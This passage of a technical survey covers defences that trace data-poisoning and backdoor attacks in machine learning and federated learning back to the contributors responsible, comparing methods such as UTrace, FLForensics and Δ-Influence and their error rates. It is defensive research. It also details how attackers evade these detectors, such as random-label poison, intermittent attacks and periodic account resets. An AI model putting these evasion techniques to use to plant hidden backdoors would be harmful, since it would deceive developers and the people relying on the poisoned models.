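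Those figures may not hold for less balanced data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested Poison Forensics on 20,431 images spread very unevenly over ten classes, where the attacker's target was one of the common classes. Poison Forensics found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. Since a tenth of the images carried the trigger, only about 37% of the flagged images were poisoned.

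Camel, a system from 2022, applies the same idea to whole contributors. According to *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024), Camel creates a separate model for each contributor by approximately unlearning all of that contributor's data, then checks whether the model still makes the mistake. The developer can prepare these models before any failure occurs, so each new failure requires only one prediction from each model.

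### When several contributors hold the poison

Approximate unlearning does not reproduce a model that never saw the data. Rose and colleagues analyse a version that trains the model to be undecided about the removed examples, giving equal probability to each of the $C$ possible labels. Suppose that the trigger never appears in clean data, that the model gives the attacker's label a probability of $p$ on triggered inputs, and that the contributor under test supplied a fraction $r$ of the poison. In their simplified analysis, unlearning that contributor changes the probability to

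$$p' = p + r\left(\frac{1}{C} - p\right)$$

With ten labels and $p = 1$, unlearning a lone attacker gives $p' = 0.1$. If attackers share the poison equally, unlearning one of two gives $p' = 0.55$, and unlearning one of four gives $p' = 0.775$. Unlearning an honest contributor leaves the probability at 1. The drop in probability therefore shrinks as the number of attackers grows, but stays above zero.

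Exact retraining is worse in this respect. Rose and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which training finds a model that minimises $\alpha L_c + (1-\alpha) L_p$, where $L_c$ is the loss on clean data, $L_p$ is the loss on poisoned data, and $\alpha$ is the clean share. Suppose some model minimises both losses at once. A large enough model can do this if clean inputs never contain the trigger, because it can learn one rule for inputs with the trigger and another for inputs without. Any model that does worse than this one on either loss also does worse on the mixture, so the best models are the same for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.

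If two contributors hold identical poisoned sub-datasets, removing one changes only $\alpha$, so the retrained model still has the backdoor. This is the masking problem of the leave-one-out test, and a more faithful unlearning method would make it worse.

Rose and colleagues designed two attacks that exploit weaknesses in approximate unlearning. In one, the attacker gives many triggered examples random labels, so that $p$ is low even before unlearning. If $p$ is 0.2 and two attackers share the poison equally, unlearning one of them lowers it only to 0.15. In the other, the trigger turns every class into a different one, such as cats into dogs and dogs into ships. The model then has to recognise the cat before it can make the intended mistake. Unlearning an honest contributor's cat pictures can damage that ability, which stops the failure and makes the honest contributor look guilty.

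### Comparing gradients

UTrace compares gradients of the loss instead of removing data. A gradient is a list of derivatives that gives the direction in which changing the parameters increases the loss fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. If the gradient for a training example points in the same direction as the gradient for the failed pair, training on that example also pushed the model towards the wrong label.

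The developer saves the model at a set $\mathcal{T}$ of checkpoints during training. The score of a training example $z$ for the failed pair $\hat z = (x, y)$ is

$$I(z, \hat z) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \eta_t\, \frac{\nabla\ell(\theta_t; z) \cdot \nabla\ell(\theta_t; \hat z)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta_t; z)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta_t; \hat z)\rVert}$$

$\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The lengths of the gradients cancel out, so an example can still score highly if its gradient is short because the model already fits it well. Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd proposed this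 score for single examples in 2022.

For a given set of checkpoints, an example's score is the same whether the training data contain one copy of it or fifty. A second contributor who supplied the same poison therefore cannot mask the first, as can happen when the developer retrains without the first contributor's data.

The remaining step is to turn the scores of examples into a score for each contributor. A plain average would hide a careful attacker, because the poison may be as little as 0.1% of the attacker's data. Imagine a contributor with 10,000 examples, of which ten are poisoned and score 0.9 while the rest score 0.05. The average is 0.0509, against 0.05 for an honest contributor. UTrace instead averages only the $k$ highest scores:

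$$s_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} I_{(j)}$$

where $I_{(1)}, \dots, I_{(k)}$ are contributor $i$'s highest scores in descending order. With $k = 10$, the attacker in this example scores 0.9.

The best value of $k$ depends on the attack. Rose and colleagues used 32 for images and text. With four attackers sharing a backdoor, increasing $k$ from 32 to 64 reduced recall from nearly 100% to under 40%, while for another attack 256 worked best. They explain that a large $k$ lets clean examples dominate the score, but that can be only part of the reason, since each of the four attackers held about 625 poisoned images.

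### How UTrace compares with removal

Rose and colleagues divided the training data among ten contributors, of whom one to four were malicious. They used four datasets (two of images, one of film reviews and one of malware) and ten attacks. To set the threshold for flagging a contributor, they trained clean models, calculated scores for those models' ordinary mistakes and chose a value that would flag only 0.1% of honest contributors. For comparison, they also scored the same contributors by approximate unlearning, the approach used in Camel.

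The table gives recall, the percentage of malicious contributors that each method flagged, for a selection of the attacks:

| Attack | Unlearning, one attacker | UTrace, one attacker | Unlearning, four attackers | UTrace, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: patch as trigger | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 95.5 |
| Images: patch as trigger, with random labels added | 22.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 95.3 |
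| Images: errors on one group of similar pictures | 92.1 | 72.2 | 1.6 | 24.0 |
| Images: errors on a single picture (Witches' Brew) | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Images: backdoor with correct labels (Sleeper Agent) | 79.4 | 35.3 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| Film reviews: writing style as trigger | 85.9 | 100.0 | 4.7 | 85.2 |
| Malware: trigger in features the model relies on | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.9 | 98.4 |
| Malware: trigger in randomly chosen features | 3.1 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

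Both methods rarely flagged honest contributors, except that unlearning flagged 2.47% of them against the plain patch backdoor with one attacker. UTrace flagged 0.02% in the same setting. Each trial had nine honest contributors, so these rates correspond to a precision of about 82% for unlearning and 99.8% for UTrace. With four attackers, unlearning flagged 0.23% of honest contributors. For the other attacks in the table, neither method flagged more than 0.1%.

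UTrace usually worked better than unlearning when several attackers shared the poison, but unlearning identified more of the Sleeper Agent attackers at every number of attackers tested. Sleeper Agent and Witches' Brew both make tiny changes to correctly labelled images, and with four attackers, neither method identified more than a tenth of them for either attack. In further tests with twenty contributors, eight of whom held the patch backdoor, UTrace's recall fell to 43.2%, while unlearning still identified all eight.

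Recall at a fixed threshold also makes unlearning look worse than it is. Rose and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the contributors, on a scale where 1 means that every attacker ranks above every honest contributor. For the writing-style backdoor with four attackers, unlearning scored 1 but flagged only 4.7% of the attackers, because most of them fell below the threshold. A developer who can investigate the highest-ranked suspects further would therefore lose much less than the table suggests.

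However, unlearning also ranked contributors badly against attacks designed to defeat it. When a single attacker combined random labels with the trigger that turns every class into another, unlearning had a ranking score of 0.315, while UTrace scored 1. A random order of ten contributors would average about 0.29.

The image experiments did not test poison at 0.1% of a contributor's data, the case that motivates averaging the top scores. Their smallest attack used 500 of 50,000 images, and even when four attackers shared these, the poison made up about 2.5% of each attacker's data. All ten contributors also had nearly the same mix of classes, so the experiments could not show whether UTrace would flag an honest contributor with unusual data, such as one who mostly supplies examples of the class that the attacker wants the model to predict.

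### Federated clients with different data

FLForensics, the method that Jia and colleagues developed for federated learning, addresses exactly this case. The server cannot see the clients' examples, so it compares the gradient for the failed pair with each client's model updates. Let $u_t^i$ be client $i$'s update in round $t$ and $\mathcal{T}_i$ the saved rounds in which it took part. The client's score is

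$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_i} \alpha_t\, \nabla\ell(\theta_t; x, y) \cdot u_t^i$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the server's learning rate. For a small step, the change in loss is roughly the gradient multiplied by the change in parameters. Each term therefore estimates how much the loss on the failed pair would have fallen in that round if the server had used only client $i$'s update. Malicious clients get high scores because their updates make the wrong label more likely.

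Some honest clients get high scores too. Suppose the attacker wants images with the trigger to be labelled "bird", and an honest client's photographs are mostly of birds. That client's updates make the model more likely to label any input "bird". FLForensics distinguishes such clients from attackers with a second score $s'_i$, calculated in the same way but for an input without the trigger, which can be random noise, again paired with the label "bird". The honest client with bird photographs has high values of both scores, an attacker has a high $s_i$ and a low $s'_i$, and most other clients have low values of both.

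The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average $s_i$ is positive. It then flags each group whose ratio of $s'_i$ to $s_i$ is no higher than the ratio for all these groups combined. At least one group always meets that condition, so the rule will probably flag honest clients if the failure was an ordinary mistake. Jia and colleagues propose first checking whether the two scores are similar in every suspect group. If they are, the failure probably did not come from an attack. In a trial with 50 failures of each kind, this check correctly classified 96% of those caused by the attack and 98% of the others.

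FLForensics comes with a mathematical guarantee, based on a definition of an attack. In every saved round, a malicious client's update must leave the loss on the failed pair no higher than an honest client's update would, and the loss on a genuine "bird" picture no lower:

$$\ell(\theta_t + u_t^{\text{mal}}; x, y) \le \ell(\theta_t + u_t^{\text{hon}}; x, y), \qquad \ell(\theta_t + u_t^{\text{mal}}; x', y) \ge \ell(\theta_t + u_t^{\text{hon}}; x', y)$$

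Here $x'$ is the genuine picture. If the loss is also approximately linear near $\theta_t$ and every client takes part in every saved round, then a malicious client's $s_i$ is at least as high as that of an honest client with few birds, and the malicious client's gap $s'_i - s_i$ is no larger than any honest client's. The proof adds up the inequalities in the definition over the saved rounds, so the guarantee is only as strong as the definition. The guarantee also allows ties and does not establish that the clustering will separate malicious clients from honest ones.

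The experimental evidence is stronger. Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on five datasets, usually with 20 malicious clients out of 100. FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In the worst case, with 40 clients, it missed one of eight attackers and flagged one of 32 honest clients. Without the second score, it flagged about a tenth or more of the honest clients in nearly every case. Performance fell somewhat as the clients' data became more dissimilar. At the most extreme setting, the method missed 15% of the attackers but still flagged no honest clients.

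An attacker can depart from the definition by behaving honestly in some rounds. When malicious clients attacked every fifth round, the backdoor still worked on 73.0% of target inputs, and FLForensics found every attacker. When they attacked every tenth round, the success rate dropped to 11.6%, and the method wrongly flagged ten of the 80 honest clients. Jia and colleagues conclude that attackers can evade FLForensics only by making the attack less effective. But attacking in random rounds gave attackers a reasonable compromise between effectiveness and evasion. When they attacked in half the rounds on average, the backdoor worked 54.5% of the time and two of the 20 attackers escaped detection. When they attacked in a fifth of the rounds on average, it worked a fifth of the time and seven escaped.

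FLForensics does not work against untargeted poisoning. Such an attack has no particular target inputs, so the failed input and the comparison input do not differ in a way that would expose the attacker.

### Starting from a single failed input

All these methods can work from one failure. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes better use of it by altering the failed input. The method starts with influence scores, which estimate how strongly each training example supports the model's wrong answer. High scores alone are a poor guide to which examples are poisoned. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, selecting high-scoring examples found all the poison, but only 2.9% of the selected images were poisoned.

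Δ-Influence then gives the failed image a random label, blurs it, rotates it or changes its colours, and recalculates the influence scores. A poisoned example supports the attacker's label on an image with the trigger, so its score drops sharply under almost every alteration. The scores of clean examples mostly change little or in no consistent direction. Δ-Influence flags the examples whose scores drop far enough under nearly all the alterations.

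In the same test, this increased precision from 2.9% to 13.3% and still found all 500 poisoned images. It therefore flagged about 3,760 images, of which about 3,260 were clean. Across three attacks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, precision ranged from 2.1% to 37.3%. Retraining without the flagged images nevertheless left the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases, compared with three for the best competing detectors. Test accuracy fell only slightly.

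Δ-Influence flags individual examples, so the developer needs provenance records to trace them to a contributor. Suppose that in the CIFAR-10 test ten contributors had supplied 5,000 images each, and one had supplied all the poison. If the false alarms were spread evenly over the clean images, the attacker would have about 800 flagged images and each honest contributor about 330, so the attacker would stand out despite the low precision. But false alarms may cluster on a contributor with unusual data, and Li and colleagues did not test the method on whole contributors.

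The Δ-Influence results for the Witches' Brew attack show that tracing a failure may not find everyone who tried to cause it. Δ-Influence flagged only 19.4% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, yet retraining without them stopped the attack completely. When the other 80.6% were removed instead, the attack still succeeded every time, so most of the poisoned images had no effect that mattered. A different contributor who had supplied only those images would have escaped notice.

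Starting from a known poisoned training image was less reliable than starting from a failure. When Li and colleagues did this in the same CIFAR-10 attack, they found 8.4% of the poison, and retraining did not weaken the attack. In a test with a patch backdoor on larger photographs, using more failed inputs raised precision from 49.0% with one to 66.7% with five, but using ten brought little further improvement.

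### What the developer must store

Some of these methods work only if the developer has saved the right information before anyone notices a failure:

| Method | What it identifies | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | Examples | The finished model and all the training data |
| Camel | Contributors | One approximately unlearned model per contributor |
| UTrace | Contributors | Models and learning rates at the checkpoints, with a compressed gradient for every example |
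| FLForensics | Clients | Global models and the participating clients' updates at the checkpoints |
| Δ-Influence | Examples | The finished model and all the training data |

Because UTrace stores gradients, contributors can delete their original data after training, which privacy law may require. To save space, it uses only the gradients of the model's last one or two layers and multiplies them by a random matrix, which shortens them while roughly preserving the similarities between them. For CIFAR-10, this left 64 numbers per image at each of 50 checkpoints. At four bytes per number, the gradients for 50,000 images take about 640 megabytes, not counting the saved models and matrices.

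FLForensics needs more space because it stores complete updates. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it saved every tenth round, and the 150 saved rounds took 15.22 gigabytes for 100 clients and a model with only about a quarter of a million parameters. The same records for a model with a billion parameters would take about 60 terabytes. With ten saved rounds instead of 150, FLForensics found every attacker in the CIFAR-10 experiment but wrongly flagged three honest clients.

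The developer also has to choose the checkpoints without knowing what the attack will be. Rose and colleagues spaced theirs evenly through training and warn that this may miss the period when the model learns the backdoor.

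## When a malicious contributor can be told from an honest one

Leave-one-out tests and traceback both give each contributor a score, and the developer must then decide which scores are bad enough to act on. The scores are most reliable when the attacker cannot forge the provenance records, either most contributors are honest or the developer has a trusted set, each contributor has supplied plenty of data, and the honest contributors' data are similar.

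### Authentic provenance and the value of grouping

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a coin lands heads, and a tenth of the reported flips may be false. If all the flips are in one unlabelled pool, an attacker who reports only heads can raise the share of heads for a fair coin from 50% to 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%. Collecting more flips does not help, because the pool looks exactly like honest flips of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time.

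Suppose that each contributor reports 100 flips of a fair coin and a tenth of the contributors are malicious. The share of heads in an honest report has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so most honest reports fall between 40% and 60%. A contributor who reports 100% heads stands out. Attackers who want to blend in can report at most about 60%, which moves the overall average only to 51%. If everyone reports 10,000 flips, most honest reports fall between 49% and 51%, and attackers who report 51% move the average by only 0.1 percentage points.

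Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, proved a general version of this. The developer wants to learn a probability distribution $p$ over a finite set of outcomes, such as the words people type after a given phrase. Each contributor supplies $n$ examples, and a share $\beta$ of the contributors are malicious. The malicious contributors may coordinate and may see all the honest data before choosing their own. Each honest contributor draws from a distribution within a distance $\eta$ of $p$, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities and runs from 0 to 2. With enough contributors, the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

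$$\lVert \hat p - p \rVert_1 = O\!\left(\eta + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $O$ hides a constant factor. They also proved that no algorithm can reliably get the error below $2\eta + \beta/\sqrt{2n}$, even with infinitely many contributors.

Their algorithm is impractical because its running time grows exponentially with the number of outcomes and its guarantee covers only cases in which fewer than one contributor in 900 is malicious. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a much faster algorithm that tolerates up to 40% malicious contributors, with an error of at most $100\,\beta\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)/n}$ when honest contributors share one distribution. Pooling all the data adds at most about $2\beta$ to the error, and because of the factor of 100, the bound is lower than that only when each contributor supplies thousands of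 examples. In simulations the algorithm did far better than this bound, often coming close to an estimator given the attackers' identities. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) extends the approach to binary classification.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, studied classifiers and other models that learn from $k$ contributors with $n$ examples each. If fewer than half of the contributors are malicious and the honest ones all draw from the same distribution, their method's error exceeds the best achievable error by roughly

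$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)\,k\,n}} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

for common types of model, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the usual error from learning on all the honest data, and the second is the cost of the attack.

They also proved that a developer who merges the data first loses this protection. For any algorithm that ignores who supplied which data, there is a task with a perfect solution on which an attacker has more than a 1 in 20 chance of pushing the error above $\beta/(8(1-\beta))$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of contributors who are malicious. If a fifth of them are malicious, this threshold is 3.1%, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

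The theorems assume that the grouping of examples by contributor is fixed, so they don't apply if the attacker can change it. Suppose 10 of 100 contributors each supply 1,000 poisoned examples. If the attacker can also rewrite the provenance records so that every contributor appears to have supplied 100 of them, all 100 contributors look equally guilty. If an attacker uses a stolen account, the records correctly identify the account that supplied the poisoned examples, but its owner did nothing wrong.

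### Learning a good model without naming the culprit

These results guarantee an accurate model or estimate, which is a weaker requirement than a correct list of attackers. Konstantinov and colleagues measure the distance between two contributors' datasets as

$$d(S_i, S_j) = \sup_{h}\,\bigl|\hat R_i(h) - \hat R_j(h)\bigr|$$

where $\hat R_i(h)$ is the average loss of model $h$ on dataset $S_i$. Two datasets are close if every model the developer might train does about equally well on both. The method keeps each contributor whose data are close to those of at least half of the others. If honest contributors are in the majority, anyone it keeps is close to at least one honest contributor, so their data can do little harm. It may therefore keep a malicious contributor whose changes are too small to matter.

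Jain and Orlitsky point out that identifying a bad batch can be impossible even for someone who knows the true distribution. Suppose the true distribution is 1,000 equally likely words and an honest contributor supplies 50 examples. At least 950 words are missing from that sample, so its distance from the true distribution is at least 1.9 out of a possible 2, almost as far as a malicious contributor's could be.

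Their algorithm instead looks for a set of outcomes on which many contributors deviate in the same harmful way, then deletes contributors at random, with a higher probability for those who deviate more. Each deletion has at least a 95% chance of removing a malicious contributor. The guarantee still allows the algorithm to delete up to a fraction $\beta/6$ of the honest contributors, which would be 150 people if 9,000 contributors were honest and 1,000 were malicious. The algorithm also leaves in malicious contributors who barely affect the average.

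The theorems also have little bearing on backdoors, because Konstantinov and colleagues measure error on inputs like those of honest contributors, which need not contain the trigger. Their filter could easily miss a backdoor too. If 1% of a contributor's examples are poisoned, any classifier's error rate on that contributor's data changes by at most one percentage point. Chance alone shifts that rate by about 1.5 points for a classifier with a 10% error rate and a contributor with 400 examples.

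### An honest majority or a trusted set

If six contributors report flips of a fair coin and six report flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, nobody can tell from the data alone which group is lying. Qiao and Valiant give this symmetry as the reason learning becomes impossible once half of the contributors are malicious. They mention two remedies from earlier research: the developer can obtain a small amount of verified data, or accept several candidate answers, one of which is right. There would be perhaps $1/(1-\beta)$ candidates, where $\beta$ is the fraction of contributors who are malicious. If three quarters were malicious, the developer would have about four candidates and would need outside information to choose among them.

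In federated learning, a round can lack an honest majority even when most clients are honest. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 at random for each round, at least half of the chosen clients are malicious in about 2.5% of rounds, or roughly five in 200.

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) tested its detector, FedMAST, as the honest majority shrank. FedMAST compares each client's update with the others in the round and with records from earlier rounds. Against an attack designed to imitate the direction of honest updates, the attack success rate averaged 1.27% with one attacker among the ten clients in each round, 3.14% with three and 8.15% with five. By the last round of the test with five attackers, it had reached 14.32%. The detector's performance probably declined gradually because it started with records from 50 attack-free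 rounds, which gave it a kind of trusted reference.

A trusted dataset can replace the majority only if it reveals the damage, as it did for the accuracy-lowering attacks in the 2017 sensor experiments. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tested backdoors in federated systems that detect network intrusions, with a trusted dataset on the server. When clients' data differed greatly, the newer of two trust-based defences reduced the attack success rate to 48%, compared with 86% for the older one, FLTrust. No defence helped against strong triggers, and the success rate stayed at about 95%. Suppressing the backdoor required knowing the trigger.

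### Enough data from each contributor

The term the attack adds to both error bounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples per contributor, and does not depend on the number of contributors. If a fifth of the contributors are malicious, $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.002 when a million examples come from 100 contributors with 10,000 each, and 0.02 when they come from 10,000 contributors with 100 each. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that recruiting more people cannot fully make up for small contributions. For a fixed share of malicious contributors, on some tasks the error exceeds $\beta/(8n)$ with a probability above 1 in 20, however many contributors take part.

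Crowdsourcing often doesn't meet this condition. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) describes a typical honest user as supplying too little data to learn a good model from, and data that may differ slightly from other people's. If such a user supplies five examples and one looks odd, the other four give the developer little help in judging it.

### When a difference between two models is real

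The developer also needs enough test data. Suppose a model classifies 90% of 1,000 test items correctly. The standard error, which measures how much this figure would typically vary between random sets of 1,000 items, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

or 0.95 percentage points. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91% after the developer removes a contributor's data, the change is about the size of the uncertainty in either figure. For two models tested on separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points.

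Testing both models on the same items usually helps, because items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Let $c$ be the number of items that only the retrained model gets right, $b$ the number that only the original model gets right, and $N$ the total. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{N}\,}$$

If $c = 12$ and $b = 2$, accuracy rises by one point with a standard error of 0.37, which is fairly strong evidence of a real difference. If $c = 60$ and $b = 50$, accuracy also rises by one point, but the standard error is 1.05, so the evidence is weak. How much pairing helps therefore depends on how often the models disagree. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared image models' accuracy on original and altered pictures, and found that pairing reduced the standard error by about 40%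 for digital alterations but by less than 10% in the most extreme tests.

Randomness in a model's answers adds further variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of test questions. In comparisons of different models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the noise from question choice was typically less than half as large as the noise in the answers. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the answer noise.

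Two training runs on identical data can also produce models of different accuracy, and testing both on the same items does not remove that difference. The developer has to repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting parameters and the order of the data. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained by trial and error, gives a formula for the number of seeds:

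$$n_s = \left\lceil \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2} \right\rceil$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the measured difference across seeds, and $\delta$ is the true difference the developer wants to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If the measured difference has a standard deviation of one point, detecting a true difference of one point takes eight seeds. Testing 1,000 contributors this way would take 8,008 training runs, instead of the 1,001 needed with one seed.

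### How many of the accused are innocent

A test that rarely makes mistakes can still accuse mostly innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 contributors are malicious and the test catches 90% of them:

| Honest contributors flagged | Attackers caught | Honest contributors accused | Share of the accused who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1% | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
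| 0.1% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the contributors are malicious and the test flags a share $t$ of attackers and a share $f$ of honest contributors, the chance that a flagged contributor is an attacker is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The usual 5% threshold for statistical significance is therefore far too loose for screening 1,000 contributors. Even the stronger of the two accuracy results above, with $c = 12$ and $b = 2$, would occur by chance for about four of 1,000 honest contributors whose data made no real difference. This is why UTrace aims to flag only 0.1% of honest contributors. Confirming with 95% confidence that a test achieves this rate takes about 3,000 independent trials on honest contributors without a single false alarm.

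False accusations are common even when many contributors are malicious. *FIDELIS* (2025) tested a detector in a federated system where a quarter of the clients were malicious. The detector usually caught 95 to 100% of malicious updates, but its F1 score was mostly between 70% and 75%, which implies that roughly four in ten accusations were false.

If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, accusing only the contributors flagged by both reduces the 50 false accusations to two or three while still catching eight of the ten attackers. But two tests that respond to the same unusual feature of a contributor's data will tend to flag the same honest people.

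### Honest contributors who resemble one another

In Qiao and Valiant's bound, the term $\eta$ measures how much honest contributors differ, and it does not shrink as the developer collects more data. Attackers can hide within these differences, and honest outliers can look like attackers. *Coward* (2025) reports both problems in federated learning with very uneven data. The malicious client's updates were slightly smaller than most honest ones and did not stand out, while some honest clients with large, lopsided datasets looked suspicious.

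One remedy is to compare each client with its own past behaviour. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this to detect backdoors. It first looks for clients whose updates differ from the others in the round. It then predicts each client's behaviour from earlier rounds, using a standard tracking method called a Kalman filter. It flags only suspects that have changed abruptly, so a client with unusual but steady data should pass.

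In 24 combinations of attack, dataset and model, the detector FLTracer found 99.13% of the attackers on average and flagged 2.29% of the honest clients. Three older detectors flagged between 18% and 29% of the honest clients. FLTracer's performance depended on how much the clients' data differed. In one test, it made no mistakes when every client had the same mix of image classes, but when each client had images of only one class, it missed 6% of the attackers and flagged 7.67% of the honest clients.

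FLTracer relies on honest clients' data changing slowly. Zhang and colleagues accept losing honest clients whose data change suddenly, which could include a phone whose owner starts typing in a new language. Their main backdoor tests also gave the detector an advantage, because the attackers behaved honestly for many rounds before starting. When an attacker started in the first round, the detector had to rely on the comparison between clients, and the backdoor worked on 13.99% of target inputs.

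*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight detectors on 20 clients with uneven data, four of them malicious. Its own detector, also called FedSurrogate, focuses on the parts of the model where clients' updates differ most, then uses scores from several rounds to clear honest clients it wrongly suspected. The Neurotoxin attack hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

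| Detector | Ordinary backdoor: attackers found | Ordinary backdoor: honest clients flagged | Neurotoxin: attackers found | Neurotoxin: honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 99.8 | 31.9 | 100 | 31.9 |
| FedGrad | 100 | 71.5 | 1.0 | 98.0 |
| AlignIns | 33.5 | 40.3 | 30.5 | 41.9 |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8 | 9.1 | 99.0 | 8.3 |

Against the Neurotoxin attack, FedGrad, which judges clients by the model's last layer, accepted the attackers and rejected nearly all the honest clients. FedSurrogate did much better, flagging only 1.1 to 1.2% of honest clients on simpler images. But a rate of 9.1% would still mean falsely accusing about 90 of 990 honest contributors.

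FLAME, which groups updates by direction, can protect a model even though its rejections are not reliable evidence that a contributor is malicious. It rejected about five of the 16 honest clients in each round, but the backdoors worked on only 1.79% of target inputs on average. It also lowered ordinary accuracy from 90.05% to 83.30%. *BackDFL* (2026), a set of tests for federated learning without a central server, also found that FLAME kept backdoors out as clients' data became more dissimilar, whereas defences that only limit or blur updates became much less effective.

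The rates in these studies are averages over all honest clients, and the mistakes may be concentrated on a few of them. Subramanian and colleagues report that FedMAST rejected 13.5% of honest updates across six experiments, but 69.2% of those from the five worst-affected clients. In a run with more uneven data, five honest clients had 82.98% of their updates rejected, compared with 19.00% for the others. Those five had a close to normal mix of image classes, so the developer could not have predicted the problem from the mix. Testing in more rounds does not correct these errors, because a developer who accused every client that FedMAST flagged in most rounds would accuse the same few honest clients every time.

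### What fake identities and collusion change

The theorems already assume that malicious contributors coordinate, so collusion alone does not break them. Fake identities do more damage because they let one attacker increase the number of malicious contributors. If accounts are free, one person can open 1,000 of them to match 1,000 honest contributors, who are then no longer a majority. The share $\beta$ then depends mainly on the cost of registering. Provenance records cannot prevent this because they identify accounts, not people.

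Fake identities also reduce the data per contributor. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents can submit one from each of 250 accounts, so grouping by account gives the developer no advantage over examining single documents. If the developer required at least 1,000 documents from every account, the attacker would have to supply 250,000 documents, although nearly all of them could be harmless.

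Some detectors try to use collusion to identify attackers. FoolsGold penalises clients whose updates are too similar, on the assumption that attackers with a common goal will send nearly identical updates. Abacha and colleagues note that honest clients' updates can also be similar when data are uneven. In their CIFAR-10 tests, FoolsGold found 62.0% of the attackers when each used the whole trigger and 58.0% when they divided it among themselves. It flagged about 40% of the honest clients in both cases.

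Detectors that use a client's history can also be evaded by an attacker who discards a suspicious account and opens another. FedMAST needs stable identifiers, and Subramanian and colleagues leave fake identities and identity resets to future work. One of its checks, which tracks slow changes in a client's updates, starts only after the client has taken part five times, so an attacker who changed accounts after every four rounds of participation would avoid it. Without that check, FedMAST's detection rate against the attack that imitates honest updates fell from 99.67% to 29.63%, and the attack success rate rose from 1.18% to 24.14%.

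## Retraining from scratch without the contributor's data

Once a developer has decided which contributor to remove, the most direct remedy is to discard the poisoned model, delete that contributor's sub-dataset $D_i$ and run the same learning algorithm $A$ from the initial state on everyone else's data. This produces the retrained model, $A(D \setminus D_i)$. Methods that need less computation are designed to produce this model or an approximation to it.

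### What retraining guarantees

Retraining never uses the records in $D_i$, so they cannot directly affect the new parameters, whatever the learning algorithm or attack. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) classifies retraining as exact unlearning and gives its main drawback as the need to store the full dataset.

The guarantee covers only $D_i$. The new model may still be inaccurate or contain a backdoor that somebody else planted. Retraining does not protect the other contributors' privacy either. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues showed in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions, even if the developer performs perfect retraining every time.

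Because training is partly random, $A(D \setminus D_i)$ is really a distribution of possible models. The usual formal definition of unlearning, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) set out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, therefore compares distributions. Let $U$ be the model that some removal method produces. For every set $R$ of possible models, the definition requires

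$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus D_i) \in R] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. Suppose $R$ is the set of models that misread a particular stop sign, and 2% of retrained models do so. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the method may produce such a model up to 3.2% of the time. Retraining meets the definition with both constants at zero.

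One retrained model that misreads the sign is therefore weak evidence that the removal failed, since it may be one of the 2%. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) shows with image classifiers that results from a single training seed can be unrepresentative.

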